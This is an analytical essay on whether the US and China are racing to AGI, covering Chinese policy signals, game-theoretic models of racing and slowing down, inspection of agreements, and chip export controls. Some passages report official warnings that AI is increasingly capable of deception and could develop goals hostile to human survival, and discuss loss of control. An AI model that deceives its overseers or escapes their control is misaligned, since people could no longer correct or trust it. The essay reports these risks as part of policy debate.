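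The foundation has better evidence from cities and provinces. In 2020 the Beijing city government helped set up the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), with support from two national ministries. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool computing power and look for new routes to AGI. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and offered subsidies to the winners of a competition, and Shanghai began its own programme in April 2025. How strong this evidence is depends on what the officials meant by AGI.

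### What the Chinese term covers

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Costigan explains that "general" here describes what the tool can be used for, whereas American definitions usually compare the system with a human mind. A model that drafts contracts, reads X-rays and plans a factory's shifts is general-purpose even if an experienced person does each job better, but most Americans in the debate would not call it AGI. A Chinese official can therefore promise to develop *tongyong* AI without expecting a machine that could take over most intellectual work.

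But some Chinese speakers use the term in the stronger sense. BIGAI's task is to build agents with humans' core cognitive abilities, which is close to the American idea. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, used the English abbreviations instead of the Chinese phrase, calling AGI a certainty and ASI, or artificial superintelligence, the ultimate goal. In the Five-Year Plan the Chinese phrase comes just before a sentence about models for particular industries, which favours the weaker sense but doesn't rule out the stronger one.

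### Computing power, money and robots

If Beijing wanted to reach AGI by training ever larger models, it would probably gather its scarce advanced chips for that purpose, but Transformer finds no concerted move to do so. The Five-Year Plan does include a national computing network. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to send work to data centres with spare capacity, after local governments built too many without checking demand. That is very different from using the best chips for a single training run. However, the plan also calls for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. If these are built, sceptics will lose one of their better arguments for doubting that Beijing is pursuing AGI in this way.

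In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a US House committee, Chan (2026) said that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Spending by Chinese companies is consistent with this. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose chief executive wants to build AGI, has raised about $2 billion in total.

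These figures are better evidence of what the companies can do than of what they want. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has also said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and a company that can't buy enough chips will spend less however ambitious it is. The state has more choice, and it has increased its AI funding since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, the first Chinese model that many people considered a breakthrough at the frontier. Miele (2026), in *La strategia cinese per l'IA*, describes a national fund of $8.2 billion from early 2025. According to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of a New York Times report, the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions of dollars more during 2025. But the national fund covers applications as well as computing power and algorithms, and the same account says China's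 leaders put immediate uses ahead of AGI. The money shows that Beijing takes AI very seriously, but not that AGI is its priority.

Some of China's leading scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs BIGAI, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Transformer cites Zhu as evidence that China isn't in Silicon Valley's race, while the Jamestown Foundation cites his institute as evidence that Beijing is pursuing AGI. Both can be right, because Zhu wants AGI but expects to reach it by a different route. China's manufacturing strength would help it on that route. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

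Chinese models perform better than these budgets suggest. In April 2026 Chan estimated that the best were several months or more behind the American frontier. He attributes their performance partly to distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, and partly to innovation. In June, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), David Edelman said that estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months. So even if the sceptics are right about China's priorities, China may be close enough to the frontier to start racing.

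### Signs of change in the second half of 2026

On the same podcast, Chan described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced AI will transform the economy but are not preoccupied with AGI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, made a similar point in September. In Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, he says that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box". Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, thinks this understates Beijing's commitment, because Beijing sees AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology. Officials' desire for control is another reason for caution about AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, reports that they want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer, and a system smarter than its supervisors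 would be hard to steer.

The official tone changed during the summer. In July, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that AI must always remain under human control. Ma (2026), in *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, took his attendance as a sign that Beijing was making AI a pillar of its geopolitical strategy. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of global technological competition. Tse says jumps in capability, serious incidents and the automation of AI development have all moved the subject up Beijing's list of priorities.

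Beijing has become more concerned about the risks of AI but does not want to slow down. China's cyberspace regulator warned in 2025 that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control, and in an update a year later it added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. Yet Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) found that officials and engineers wanted to catch up with the United States first. Some engineers thought an existential threat was far off because their models were less advanced. By that reasoning, their worries should grow as the models improve.

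The clearest change came in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival (reported in jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and it may express only the journal's view.

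Chinese companies were also talking more openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post's author has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Chan's verdict five months earlier was different, but it was mainly about policymakers, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. If the impression is correct, these companies may expect to build AGI without gaining a decisive strategic advantage from it, and would then lack the main American reason for racing.

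### Students at Tsinghua and Peking universities

Evidence about the Chinese public is older and more limited. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at China's two most prestigious universities, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They recruited respondents through "Treehole", online forums open only to current students, and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

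| Statement or proposal | Agree | Neutral or unsure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause large-scale AI development worldwide for at least six months | 35% | 21% | 43% |
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 12% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the US | 26% | 14% | 61% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 18% | 33% |

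The students were much less likely to support a pause than Americans, 51 to 61 percent of whom backed one in 2023 polls. But at least 65 percent of the students must have thought both that AI would do more good than harm and that the government should regulate it. Corvino and Li point out that in other countries, optimists about AI usually want less regulation.

In a separate survey of Chinese respondents by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research group, 91 percent wanted a framework for ethics, safety and governance to be compulsory for every large model used in social services. Only 27 percent supported a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and fewer than 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models.

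Some of the students may have given politically safe answers. Their responses on regulation and cooperation match the government's preferences, and they had to supply their WeChat IDs to get paid. The item on cooperation is ambiguous, because a student who thinks AI will be dangerous even if the two countries cooperate would disagree with it too. The survey had no question about when AGI would arrive or whether China should try to build it first.

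The survey also can't show what officials think. The people who run ministries now belong to another generation and have access to different information, though graduates of these universities may well run them in 20 years. The answers also predate DeepSeek's success and the incidents of 2026. More recent street interviews by AFP in Shanghai, which Gulf News published in September 2026, found broad support for tight regulation. One woman compared AI companies to drivers, who would never ask for every light to be red. AFP interviewed only a few passers-by, however, so its report can't replace a new survey.

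### A fiction that could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of frontier AI at Cambridge, has made the best-known case that the US-China race to AGI is imaginary. He and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and consider current methods promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race is between American companies.

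Elsewhere he calls the race to a decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing in it could make it true. If Washington races because it thinks Beijing is racing, Beijing may decide that AGI is worth racing for, and Chinese officials who prefer factory robots or safety rules may lose the argument at home. There is some evidence of this. When the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai complained that the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails in China. Chips are a partial precedent. Chan says American restrictions drove Beijing into a Manhattan Project-style programme to make its own, although Beijing was responding to being denied chips rather than to a race.

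Some argue against relying on Beijing's current preference for AI applications over AGI, because a rival's aims can change faster than anyone can respond. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI. The Politburo could make AGI a national goal in one meeting, while the United States might need years to build data centres or secure its laboratories against spies. Xi said in February 2026 that one of China's advantages is its ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings. A policy that is safe only while Beijing prefers applications could therefore fail with little warning.

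This is a good reason to watch China closely, but it doesn't justify acting as though Beijing had already decided to make a serious attempt at AGI. Even if it did decide to, it would still need more advanced chips. Chan identifies their manufacture as China's main bottleneck, and Chinese foundries expect to take one or two years to raise output from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000. Unless China stole a finished model, the attempt would take time and leave traces, such as work on the giant clusters that are now only under study, or orders to companies to hand over their chips.

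Ó hÉigeartaigh and Aschenbrenner both assume that Beijing's aims can change, but they differ over what would change them. Ó hÉigeartaigh worries about the effect of American talk and policy, whereas Aschenbrenner expected China to start taking AGI seriously whatever Washington said. Tse's account of 2026 gives Aschenbrenner some support, since advances and accidents in AI itself got Beijing's attention. But American laboratories were ahead throughout that year, so the speed of their progress was probably much of the reason Beijing took notice.

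## The argument that a near AGI calls for slowing down or for agreement with China

People who expect AGI within a few years can also conclude that the United States should slow down or seek an agreement with China, if they accept two further premises. The first is that developers who hurry are more likely to lose control of what they build, because they have less time to test it and more reason to skip precautions. The second is that a loss of control would harm both countries, whichever caused it. If both premises hold, a short timeline is a reason to worry about speed, because it leaves little time to learn how to control AGI.

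Slowing down alone would make an American accident less likely, but it might leave AGI development to a less careful rival, so the two premises do not show that America should do it. Most serious work on this argument is therefore about when one country can rely on the other to slow down too, and much of it uses game theory.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

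A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team lowers its safety for as long as the better chance of winning is worth the added risk. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, they all settle on the same level:

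s = µ / (e × n)

Here *n* is the number of teams and µ is the range of their capabilities. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take every precaution. With µ set to 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
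|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, the contest is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most cases, when there are fewer teams. These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes that an AI built without precautions always ends in disaster. Somebody who thinks AGI will be easy to control would reject that assumption. The model also has no dates, so it supports slowing down only if AGI being near makes the contest closer or more hostile. Companies are allowing less time for outside testing, which is some evidence that close competition reduces precautions.

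Surprisingly, information usually makes things worse in the model, because a team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions it would otherwise have kept. This is weaker evidence against Kreps's proposal for more transparency, and against inspections, than it may seem. The teams in the model learn only about capability and have no way of making an agreement, whereas inspectors would also tell each side whether the other was keeping to one. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could allow teams to take more precautions than they would choose separately, and they warn that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Inspections could still carry some of the risk found in the model, because an inspector who visits a data centre to check on safety may also find out how far ahead its owner is.

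### The case against racing on its own assumptions

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept what advocates of racing claim about superintelligence, but argue that those claims make racing a bad idea. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

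Mueller warns that on these assumptions China would have good reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America might avoid this. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing. America might hide the project, but one that large is very hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that America had no lead to use for safety work. Better protection against spies would not remove the danger, because China would have more reason to attack if it could no longer keep up by stealing research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

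The assumption of a decisive advantage also makes loss of control more worrying, because a system that could defeat a nuclear power's armed forces could presumably defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead would become decisive only if AI improved extremely quickly, because rivals would see a gradual advance coming and copy or disrupt it. Such rapid improvement would also leave researchers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work.

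This is a strong reply to Aschenbrenner, who accepts the premise and most of the dangers, but a weaker one to anyone who, like Fearon, doubts that AGI would be decisive. Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he points out that even North Korea, with its tiny economy, is safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He concludes that reaching AGI first would not bring a military leap that could justify a panicked response.

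Fearon disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about what AGI would do, but together their arguments leave little reason to race for dominance. Trying to get AGI first invites an attack if AGI would be decisive, and there is less to win if it wouldn't be. This objection doesn't apply to a race for economic growth or market share, because its aims are more modest. Its supporters would still have to show that those gains are worth the added risk of an accident.

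Fearon's main worry is that AGI would help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons or run campaigns of mass subversion. The United States and China could share an interest in preventing this, although he thinks AI's many legitimate uses would make cooperation extremely difficult. Most of his argument does not depend on when AGI arrives, but he finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because governments might panic.

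### When slowing down together is stable

A small game shows what has to be true for both countries to slow down. Give each outcome a score from 1 to 4, with the American score first:

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China slows, America gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If China races, America gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. America therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true of China. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down doesn't solve it, because each country would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

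Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2.5. If China slows, America does better by slowing too, and neither country can gain by changing course alone. But if China races, America still does better by racing, so a race is stable as well. What America should do now depends on what it expects of China. If it thinks China will slow with probability *p*, its expected scores are:

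Slowing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

Racing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Slowing is at least as good as racing if *p* is two thirds or more. If racing alone were worth only 1, one third would be enough. Katzke and Futerman, who call this situation a trust dilemma, also conclude that the more dangerous racing is, the less the two countries need to trust each other.

The score for racing alone depends on what a government wants as well as on the danger, and either could lower it from 4 to 2.5. A government that races only because it fears Chinese domination gains little from racing once it knows that China has stopped, while one that wants to dominate may still accept a considerable risk. Katzke and Futerman assume the defensive motive, but Aschenbrenner and Amodei both wanted to use an American lead to set the terms for other countries, so Beijing could reasonably doubt that America would stop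 once it felt safe.

An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a government with purely defensive motives might still race. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States refrains. If it considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as a loss of control, it goes ahead. But if inspections could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to 5 percent, the United States would refrain, even though it still considered the two outcomes equally bad.

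### How a nearer date changes the game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, work out where the scores in such a game might come from. The country that builds AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*. If either country speeds up by neglecting precautions, both pay a cost, *c*, for risks such as loss of control or war. A country that keeps to the slower pace while its rival speeds up still has some chance, *x*, of coming first, but less than half. The advantage of speeding up alone, before the cost of the risk, is:

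gain = (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, slowing together is stable. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, which makes the gain 2. If *c* is 1, both countries speed up, but if *c* is 3, they can both hold back. A country should hold back if it thinks the probability that the other will do the same is at least the gain divided by *c*. The trust required is therefore again two thirds when *c* is 3, and one quarter when *c* is 8.

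The authors then let the countries play repeatedly, with some chance each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both earn ordinary returns from better AI. If both countries commit themselves to a pace until AGI arrives, holding back together is stable when:

((1 − p) / p) × (gain − c) < C − F

In this formula *p* is the chance that AGI does *not* arrive in a given round. *C* is what each country earns per round while both hold back, and *F* is what a country earns by speeding up alone. Taking a round to be a year and keeping the gain at 2, the results are:

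| | 10% chance of AGI each year | 50% chance of AGI each year |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cost of 1, less than the gain | Holding back must earn over 0.11 more per year than speeding up | Holding back must earn over 1 more per year |
| Shared cost of 3, more than the gain | Holding back is stable unless speeding up earns at least 0.11 more per year | Holding back is stable unless speeding up earns at least 1 more per year |

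If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the average wait is ten years, and at 50 percent it is two. Abraham and colleagues emphasise that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely in any one round. This holds in the first row, where the prize outweighs the danger. In the second row, a near AGI makes cooperation easier because the danger is close enough to outweigh several years of higher profits. A short timeline therefore strengthens whichever consideration was already larger, which helps explain why it leads some people to favour a race and others to favour a treaty.

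There is a little evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises in which participants advised the US government after a fictional AGI breakthrough. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left to act. Participants who thought AGI gave its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. These were invited participants in a game, so their reactions may not be typical of officials or voters.

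The least realistic assumption in the RAND study is that the two countries have the same view of the risks. Suppose American leaders value racing alone at only 2.5, as in the small game above, while China's leaders still value it at 4. China will race, and America's best reply is to race as well, even if it is right about the danger. Someone can therefore be very worried about loss of control and still oppose slowing down, because Beijing isn't worried enough. The reports that Chinese officials want to catch up before slowing down give this position some support. Advocates of an agreement would therefore have to persuade Beijing as well as Washington.

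Other models lead to different conclusions. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) begins with a game in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both countries sabotage each other. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that self-interest could instead lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Mathematics alone can't settle this disagreement because the result depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

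### Whether anyone could check an agreement

In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to slow down would need penalties as well as good information, because racing has the higher payoff even when one side knows the other has slowed down. In the second version of the game, where racing while the other side slows down has a payoff of 2.5, good information can be enough even if it is imperfect.

Suppose America thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China is complying, slightly less than the two thirds it needs. Inspectors then visit. They would catch only a quarter of violations, but they never accuse an innocent country. If they find nothing, the chance that China is complying rises to:

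0.60 / (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.75) = 0.67

That is just enough, but if America had started at 30 percent, the inspectors would have to catch about 79 percent of violations to have the same effect. How good a treaty's inspections must be therefore depends heavily on how suspicious the two sides are when they sign it.

Many specialists doubt that AI can be inspected even this well. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the 2025 collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are often identical and both countries use it widely. Inspectors would therefore need access to military and economic secrets, and a government might well prefer an arms race to granting that access.

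Katzke and Futerman draw a more hopeful conclusion from Vaynman and Volpe's own earlier research, which found that arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and it isn't integrated into the economy. They agree that controlling AI in general would fail. But they argue that a project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and that no economy yet depends on superintelligence because it doesn't exist. They admit that inspection would be harder if developers could train such a system across many smaller sites or with far fewer chips. Their case is also weaker if AGI emerges from ordinary improvements to commercial models, since there would be no separate project to ban.

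The more practical proposals focus on chips. In his chapter of the same collection, Brundage notes that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips and that each chip can do only a limited number of calculations per second. Inspectors could therefore ask each country to account for how its chips had been used, and try to reduce the "dark compute" that nobody could explain. Knowing where the chips are would not be enough, because a Chinese company might be renting a data centre in another country.

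Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, proposes a registry of advanced chips and their owners. He thinks American intelligence agencies could find a large share of the world's chips without China's help, because data centres are big and give off a lot of heat. He also wants the government to develop equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. This would make an agreement cheaper, because companies could keep selling their existing products. The plan would need a few thousand trained installers and auditors, and the equipment still has to be designed and tested.

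Vaynman and Volpe propose a more modest step, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems easy to tell apart from civilian ones, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets. This could reduce the danger of one side mistaking a civilian system for a weapon, but members could meet all the cartel's standards and still race to AGI.

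### Cheating and the shortage of time

Critics of an agreement expect China to cheat, and they can point to examples from the history of arms control. Brundage himself cites the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then violated it. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rational government would have no reason to cheat if racing were as dangerous as they believe. Their argument relies too much on everyone sharing that belief. A government could accept that superintelligence is dangerous in general and still convince itself that its own scientists had made it safe.

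Brundage would enforce an agreement by making access to new chips depend on compliance, with the possibility of switching the chips off remotely. He would add tariffs, embargoes and, in extreme cases, the threat of force. Penalties involving chips will lose some of their effect as China makes more of its own. But if America caught China cheating early, it could resume its own work with more computing power and a lead of at least some months. Cheating is most dangerous if it goes unnoticed for longer than that lead.

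Brundage also identifies limits both countries might want to keep. Neither gains if the other loses control of its AI, and neither wants terrorists or small states to steal a frontier model. Each might even want the other to have good AI security, just as each generally wants the other's nuclear weapons to be secure.

Short timelines leave less time to reach an agreement. Arms control agreements have taken years to research, negotiate and put into practice. If AGI arrives by the end of 2027, as Brundage predicts, negotiations that began in 2026 would probably produce a full treaty too late.

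Marsh proposes a much smaller first step, in which the two countries would tell each other about their progress in AI and inspect each other's large data centres, without yet promising to limit anything. They could then agree on limits quickly if both became alarmed. He argues that waiting makes an agreement harder to verify, because China is building up its own chip industry and the world's stock of chips is growing. On this view, a short timeline is a reason to start talking immediately. A RAND newsletter quotes researchers at the organisation who also see "an urgency now" to lay a foundation for cooperation.

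This is a sensible reply, but it makes the slowdown depend on a later agreement, which the two governments might have to negotiate during a crisis. Marsh considers a verified international slowdown the best of his four broad scenarios for the development of AGI, but also the least likely. He still recommends preparing for it, because the preparations require few resources and the alternatives near the end of a race are bad. The leading country could hand control to AI systems it does not fully trust, or it could sabotage its rivals and risk a war.

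Marsh is less sure whether America should also improve its chances of winning a race. A stronger American position might persuade Beijing to negotiate, since China would have more to lose if talks failed. It might also frighten Beijing and make Washington less interested in a deal. Someone who wants an agreement could therefore support or oppose a larger American lead, depending on which government they think is more reluctant.

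### Talking to China while competing with it

Several policy researchers think the US government can prepare for a near AGI without choosing between a race and a treaty. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, assumes that AGI is imminent or has already arrived. It lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political upheaval. A country that built AGI first would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to find valuable uses for AGI that cost less than the alternatives.

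CNAS's recommendations show that it is possible to expect AGI without calling for a slowdown. CNAS wants diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda, and better ways of tracking progress towards it. It also wants Washington to keep American technology out of China's AI industry, to rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China succeeds first. Each of these measures may be prudent alone, but they conflict. If Beijing learns that Washington is rehearsing ways to stop its AI projects, it will be less likely to believe that America would keep an agreement.

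Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose instead to make America less vulnerable if it comes second to AGI. They draw on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. A more resilient country would have less reason to panic about a rival's breakthrough, and they want to build that resilience without disrupting American progress in AI. In terms of the game, their strategy makes slowing alone less dangerous, because a country that can survive its rival's AGI has less to fear if it wrongly trusts the rival to slow down too. The strategy does much less to reduce the danger that America will lose control of its own systems.

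### The calls for restraint in 2026

The argument for slowing down gained influential supporters in 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter by employees, appeared in July. In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry over the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what other companies did. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together,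 and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own.

Amodei's plan involves China in its last step, global cooperation on the pace of AI, which would achieve little without the second-largest developer. Neither company's promise depended on China or required anyone to slow down. Evaluators could still help make a slowdown possible, because companies face the same trust problem as countries and would need a way to check on each other.

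The two governments had already begun to talk. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May, and CNAS says they instructed their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions. In September they went further and announced an incident channel and an official dialogue, although Trump continued to reject any slowdown. An incident channel could help prevent a war by miscalculation, but it doesn't affect how fast either country develops AI. Brundage warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems attack and retaliate before any human understands what is happening, and he thinks existing hotlines may be too slow for it unless governments prepare in advance.

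According to the American account, both sides had agreed to call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". But China used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, as The Express Tribune (2026) reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange was due by November.

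## Why the expected date divides opinion on selling chips to China

Americans who want their country to stay ahead of China disagree about whether to sell it AI chips. Some want to sell them to keep Chinese developers using American technology, while others want to withhold the best ones to keep those developers from reaching the frontier. The two policies are compatible in most of the world, because the United States can sell chips to Brazil and refuse them to China. They conflict over China itself and over data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

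Export controls make good chips scarce in China straight away, but they also give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Those chipmakers then have more money and more customers to learn from, so in ten years China may need American chips less than it would have without the controls. Someone who expects AGI soon will therefore care mostly about the shortage, while someone who expects it late has more reason to worry about the growth of China's chip industry.

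### The case for selling and the case for denial

Transformer reports that David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Developers write their programs for a particular chipmaker's software (Nvidia's is CUDA), and switching takes work. If Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers will struggle to find customers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", as quoted in Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

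None of this depends on AGI. If Sriram Krishnan is right to dismiss the idea that AGI is imminent, the contest is mostly for customers, and turning away one as large as China is costly. Someone who thinks AGI is close can also want to keep China dependent on US technology, but would have to explain why keeping Chinese developers on CUDA for a few more years is worth giving China the chips to reach AGI.

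Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials behind the Biden administration's controls, doubts that the dependence would last. In *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 ChinaTalk interview given when he was head of national security policy at Anthropic, he says China typically buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes out the American supplier and competes for the supplier's customers abroad. Anthropic trains models on Amazon's chips, and Google uses its own. If companies can manage without CUDA for purely commercial reasons, a determined government probably can too.

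Selling chips to China could also weaken America's position elsewhere. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China can export its older chips to poorer countries because American chips help meet demand in China. If so, export controls would reduce America's market share in China but might protect its share elsewhere. Nvidia and Anthropic both have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who want them.

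### An example with an eight-year window

Suppose that without controls China always trails the United States by half a year. With controls it trails by two years for the next eight years, but after that its own chip industry puts it half a year ahead. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives within eight years, and count a Chinese lead as a negative American one. The expected American lead when AGI arrives is:

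With controls: 2p − 0.5(1 − p) = 2.5p − 0.5

Without controls: 0.5

Controls therefore give the larger expected lead only if *p* is at least 40 percent.

People who agree about chips and about China can still disagree about chip controls because they expect AGI at different times. Chhabra gave a 60 or 70 percent chance of transformative AI within three years. At 70 percent, controls give an expected American lead of 1.25 years, so on these numbers he is right to want them. Forecasters on Metaculus, who expect AGI in October 2032, should want them too. But the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave answers that imply only a 20 percent chance by 2039. On that forecast, controls would reduce the expected American lead to zero or less.

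The figures are invented, and the threshold moves a long way when they change:

| Change to the example | Chance of AGI within eight years at which controls break even |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Smuggling and rented chips cut the early lead from two years to one | 67% |
| China is two years ahead after the eight years, instead of half a year | 63% |
| China only draws level after the eight years | 25% |
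| China moves half a year ahead after eight years even without controls | 0% |

The last row matters most. If China will build its own chip industry with or without export controls, the controls have no later downside, and people can support them without expecting AGI soon.

People might also care about things other than the expected lead. In the original example, China never gets ahead without controls, but with them it is ahead if AGI takes more than eight years. Someone who fears above all that China will be first should therefore oppose controls, even if AGI is 70 percent likely to come within the window. But the lead without controls is never longer than six months, so someone who wants at least a year's lead, to give developers time to stop and work on safety, should support controls even if AGI is unlikely to come within the window.

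A government could lift the controls after a few years if AGI still looked distant, but China would keep any factories it had built in the meantime.

### Sullivan's planning assumption

Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in the summer of 2025 that powerful AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility and that the government had to plan for it. But he didn't think it was certain by 2027, 2028 or even 2030, because very well-informed people disagreed about when AGI would arrive.

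In the example, controls would leave the United States behind on average if AGI had only a 10 percent chance of arriving within eight years. But Sullivan also opposes selling advanced chips to a military competitor because they can help China build weapons and gather intelligence. He doesn't think the United States could sell chips for hospitals and refuse them for missiles, because Chinese technology companies have close ties to the armed forces. If someone valued the military benefit of controls as highly as an extra three months of lead, the break-even chance of AGI would fall from 40 to 30 percent.

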